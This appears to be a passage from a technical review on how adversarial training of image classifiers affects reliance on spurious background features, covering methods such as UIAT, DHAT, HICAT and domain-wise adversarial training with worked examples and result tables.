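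Low clean accuracy could explain part of this. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which more accurate models relied less on backgrounds, and adversarial training greatly reduces accuracy on ImageNet. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 75.80% on clean images, compared with 56.13% at the highest ℓ2 budget and 54.53% at the highest ℓ∞ budget. A network that recognises less of the object may have to rely more on the background. But accuracy alone cannot explain the results, because the ℓ2 networks relied on backgrounds more than the ℓ∞ networks did, even though their clean accuracy was similar at each of the five levels. *Corner Cases* also cites a finding that training data influence spurious reliance more than the training method does.

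Moayeri and colleagues also showed that a spurious cue can make a network *more* robust. They raised one colour channel of each CIFAR-10 image by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most images from five classes became redder, and most from the other five became greener. They then trained ResNet-18s with standard training and attacked them on test images with the same colour cue. Accuracy under attack rose as colour became a more reliable indicator of the class, and the gain was up to four times the gain in accuracy on clean images. An attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can undo only about an eighth of this colour shift.

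### When reliance falls

About half of the ℓ∞ networks did not have larger gaps than ordinary networks, although ℓ∞ is the usual norm on CIFAR-10. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies when ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features. In its model, one feature always reflects the label, a spurious feature matches the label only in some proportion of cases, and both are noisy. Ordinary training therefore uses the spurious feature too, so perturbations can reduce reliance on it as well as increase it. To keep the mathematics manageable, Wang, Pan and Wang train a classifier on clean data, perturb the data against it once, and train a second classifier on the result.

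A simplified calculation shows the mechanism, using each feature's average agreement with the label. A core feature of strength 1 has an agreement of 1, while a spurious feature of the same strength that matches the label 75% of the time has an agreement of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the first classifier gives both features positive weight, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.3 lowers both agreements by 0.3.

| Case | Core, clean → attacked | Spurious, clean → attacked | Spurious relative to core |
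|---|---|---|---|
| 75% match, equal strength | 1.0 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 0.2 | 0.50 → 0.29 |
| 95% match, spurious twice as strong | 1.0 → 0.7 | 1.8 → 1.5 | 1.80 → 2.14 |
| 95% match, core twice as strong | 2.0 → 1.7 | 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.45 → 0.35 |

The attack subtracts the same amount from both features, so the weaker one loses a larger proportion of its value and the stronger one's relative advantage grows. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that ℓ∞ perturbations reduced spurious reliance for a broad range of features under moderate bias, but under extreme bias did so only if the core feature's two classes lay far apart relative to the noise. Standard adversarial training gave similar results, but the data were synthetic and matched the theory's assumptions.

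### Training towards higher confidence

Some methods also train on perturbations that make the correct answer easier to predict. An inverse adversarial example is an image changed, within a perturbation budget, to *lower* the loss. UIAT, a 2023 method, uses the network's confident predictions on these images as targets for its predictions on attacked images.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, argue that this confidence comes partly from the background. They used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to a class score. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they measured how much each heat map overlapped with the foreground and the background, using intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. As the inverse perturbations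 grew stronger, UIAT's heat maps overlapped much more with the background than those of an ordinary adversarially trained network, but no more with the foreground.

This measurement is partly circular because activation maps also defined the two regions, with high activation counted as foreground and low activation as background. If a network normally recognises sheep by the grass, the grass counts as foreground. The comparison shows that inverse perturbations move the heat map away from where it usually falls, which may not be on the object.

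Grad-CAM is also an imperfect guide to what causes a prediction. Its heatmaps are coarse because it works from a late layer of the network, which has only 4 by 4 cells for the whole image in the usual CIFAR version of a ResNet-18. It may also highlight a region that could be altered without changing the prediction. Replacing the background or adding noise to it, as Moayeri and colleagues did, is a more direct test because it changes the suspected cause.

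The proposed remedy, DHAT, corrects the targets:

1. Generate an inverse adversarial example and compute its logits.
2. Use a heat map to remove the foreground, and compute the logits of the background alone.
3. Subtract the background logits from the full ones.
4. Train the network to match the result on attacked images, with a KL penalty.
5. Add a second penalty that makes the full logits point in a different direction from the background logits.

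Suppose an image of a snowplow has logits of 6 for "snowplow" and 1 for "tractor", and its snowy background alone has logits of 3 and 0. Subtracting the background's logits leaves 3 and 1, which lowers the confidence in "snowplow" from 99% to 88%, even though snow is a reasonable clue to a snowplow.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, therefore asked in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* which classes benefit from their backgrounds. They took 50 images from every ImageNet class and removed the backgrounds with SAM, a general model for outlining objects. Accuracy fell sharply for some classes but barely fell, or rose, for others. Their method, HICAT, subtracts only a fraction w of the background logits, where w = (1 − g)/2 and g, which ranges from −1 to 1, estimates how helpful the background is. With g = 0.6, the snowplow example is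 left with logits of 5.4 and 1, and its confidence stays at about 99%.

A small network learns to predict g from scores that compare a separate classifier's confidence in the correct class on two images, the original and a version with noise in place of the object:

b = (s⁺ − s⁻)/(s⁺ + s⁻ + ξ)

Here s⁺ is how much higher the model's confidence is on the original image than on the background alone, s⁻ is how much lower it is, and ξ is a small constant. Only one of s⁺ and s⁻ can be above zero, so b is nearly always close to +1 or −1. It is close to +1 whenever the object raises confidence noticeably, even if the background is misleading. For example, if an image of a land bird over water gives 60% confidence in "land bird" and the water alone gives 5%, b is about +1, so HICAT would treat the water as supportive even though it points to the wrong class.

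Both methods nevertheless did better than their baselines. All the networks below are WRN-28-10s with the same training schedule, and SGLR is a method that trains on softened labels. AutoAttack (AA) used 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. Results are in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AA | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AA | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
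| SGLR | 85.76 | 52.07 | 61.02 | 28.50 | 63.46 | 39.47 |
| UIAT | 82.94 | 52.17 | 57.65 | 29.03 | 62.64 | 40.18 |
| DHAT | 83.95 | 53.10 | 59.14 | 30.17 | 65.90 | 41.70 |
| HICAT | 85.92 | 54.56 | 62.38 | 31.24 | 67.12 | 42.85 |

HICAT scores 2.2 to 2.7 points higher than UIAT under AutoAttack and also has higher clean accuracy. Its best CIFAR-10 score, 62.17% with a larger network and 200,000 synthetic images, is more than eleven points below the RobustBench record.

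The adaptive weight seems to matter despite the flaw in the score. With w fixed at one half for every image, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.99%, about the same as DHAT's. It rose to 53.73% with one weight per class and to the 54.56% in the table with one per image. However, in the two papers' ablations on a ResNet-18, the complete DHAT and the complete HICAT have the same clean accuracy (79.28%), PGD-10 accuracy (57.21%) and AutoAttack accuracy (50.25%). Two different methods are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places on all three, so one row is probably a mistake. If both are correct, HICAT was no more accurate than DHAT on that network.

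Better masks helped more than adaptive subtraction. With masks from SAM, DHAT reached 56.38% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and HICAT reached 56.10%. HICAT still had higher clean accuracy, at 87.42% compared with DHAT's 85.65%. These figures suggest that Grad-CAM had often misplaced the boundary between object and background, and that separating the two correctly improves robustness. Part of the improvement could come from SAM's extensive training, since SAM's outlines give the network information that the network's training images lack.

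Both papers treat the robust gap, the difference in robust accuracy between training and test images, as a sign of reliance on spurious features. On CIFAR-10, this gap fell from 7.92 points with UIAT to 3.51 with DHAT and 2.86 with HICAT. But the gap measures robust overfitting. A network can rely on water to recognize ships without any gap if ships appear on water in both the training and test images. Neither paper reports a test with swapped backgrounds, so their results do not show that the final networks rely less on backgrounds.

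### Invariance across environments

A network cannot tell from one set of photographs which of two equally reliable cues is spurious. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses data from several environments, such as different locations, and looks for features for which the same classifier is best in all of them. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that both IRM and adversarial training amount to ordinary training plus a penalty on a gradient. For small budgets, the adversarial loss is approximately

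E[ℓ(x, y)] + ε · E‖∇ₓ ℓ(x, y)‖

where ℓ is the loss on one image. The practical version of IRM instead multiplies the network's output by a factor, takes the gradient of an environment's average loss with respect to that factor, and penalizes its square.

Xin and colleagues propose domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), which applies one shared perturbation to all images from an environment. DAT penalizes the norm of the average gradient, ‖E ∇ₓ ℓ‖, whereas ordinary adversarial training penalizes the average of the gradient norms. If the gradient at some pixel is +3 for one image and −3 for another, the ordinary penalty is 3, but the DAT penalty is 0 because the gradients cancel. If both gradients are +3, both penalties are 3. DAT therefore targets sensitivities that an environment's images have in common, which Xin and colleagues expect to include sensitivity to a shared background such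 as grass.

They prove that the IRM penalty is the square of a reweighted version of DAT's. The two penalties are nearly the same when every environment contains a single image, but only for a perturbation that scales all the pixel values slightly up or down, x ± εx. IRM's factor scales the network's output, and in a network without bias terms, scaling the input has the same effect. A real attack would use a far more harmful direction, so the result connects the formulas of the two penalties but does not show that adversarial training finds invariant features.

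Xin and colleagues trained models on ImageNet-9 images of objects with backgrounds from the same class, then tested them on objects with random backgrounds. DAT scored 72.6% and ordinary training 71.9%. The 0.7-point difference is in the expected direction but is weak evidence that DAT removes background information. They also report that DAT beats ordinary training on benchmarks where the relation between a spurious feature and the label changes, and on benchmarks with new styles, such as testing on sketches after training on cartoons. They note that the small perturbations used in adversarial training are poorly suited to handling correlations with backgrounds.

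One can also think of the attacker as creating the environments. Each permitted perturbation produces a slightly different dataset, and training favours features that predict the label in all of them. If no perturbation within the budget can turn grass into water, the relation between grass and sheep is the same in every environment, so adversarial training favours grass as a predictor of sheep.

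### Two spurious features and one budget

This suggests how both sides could be partly right. Suppose each image has two spurious features, a faint texture and a background. The texture has a value of +0.02 or −0.02, and its sign matches the label in 95% of images. The background has a value of +0.30 or −0.30, and its sign matches the label in 90%. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can reverse the texture's sign in every image but can only reduce the background's magnitude from 0.30 to 0.269. The last column shows accuracy on images with randomly substituted backgrounds.

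| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Background | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Ordinary training makes the network rely on the texture because it predicts the label more accurately than the background does. Under the worst attack, each unit of weight on the texture changes the average margin by 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.031 = −0.013, and each unit on the background changes it by 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.031 = 0.209. Adversarial training therefore drops the texture and keeps the background. Robust accuracy rises from 0% to 90%, while accuracy on random backgrounds falls from 95% to 50%. If the network could also recognise the object's shape, another large feature, it would use that too, and the weight on the background would depend on how well the shape and the background each predict the label in the training data.

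The colour experiment and the linear theory's result for large spurious features under ℓ∞ both fit this explanation. So does Crawford and colleagues' finding that adversarial training moves networks to features that take larger perturbations to change. Moayeri and colleagues use scale to explain why ℓ∞ training reduced sensitivity to the object on RIVAL10 but had no consistent effect on Salient ImageNet-1M. They suggest that with 1,000 classes instead of ten, a smaller change is enough to make a background resemble that of a wrong class. They offer this as a conjecture and did not measure the backgrounds' scale.

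Such a measurement would be difficult because the relevant size depends on how the network represents the background, not only on the visible difference between grass and water. In an ordinary network, an imperceptible perturbation may change that representation completely. The explanation therefore also requires adversarial training to teach networks to recognise backgrounds robustly. This is plausible because the training objective does not distinguish backgrounds from objects.

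The causal account needs to be qualified, because dependence on a spurious feature causes vulnerability only when an attack can change that feature within the budget. A spurious feature that is too large to change can raise robust accuracy for as long as its correlation holds. Adversarial training will also discard a faint causal feature, such as a pattern in a cat's fur, as readily as a faint spurious one, such as a pattern in the carpet.

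This concession weakens CausalAdv's explanation of vulnerability more than its objective. If an attack cannot alter the background, the style term has no difference between clean and attacked data to penalize, however much the network relies on the background. CausalAdv could therefore improve robust accuracy and still produce a network that fails on images of sheep on sand. To prevent that, the training data would need to include sheep on sand, or environments in which the backgrounds differ.
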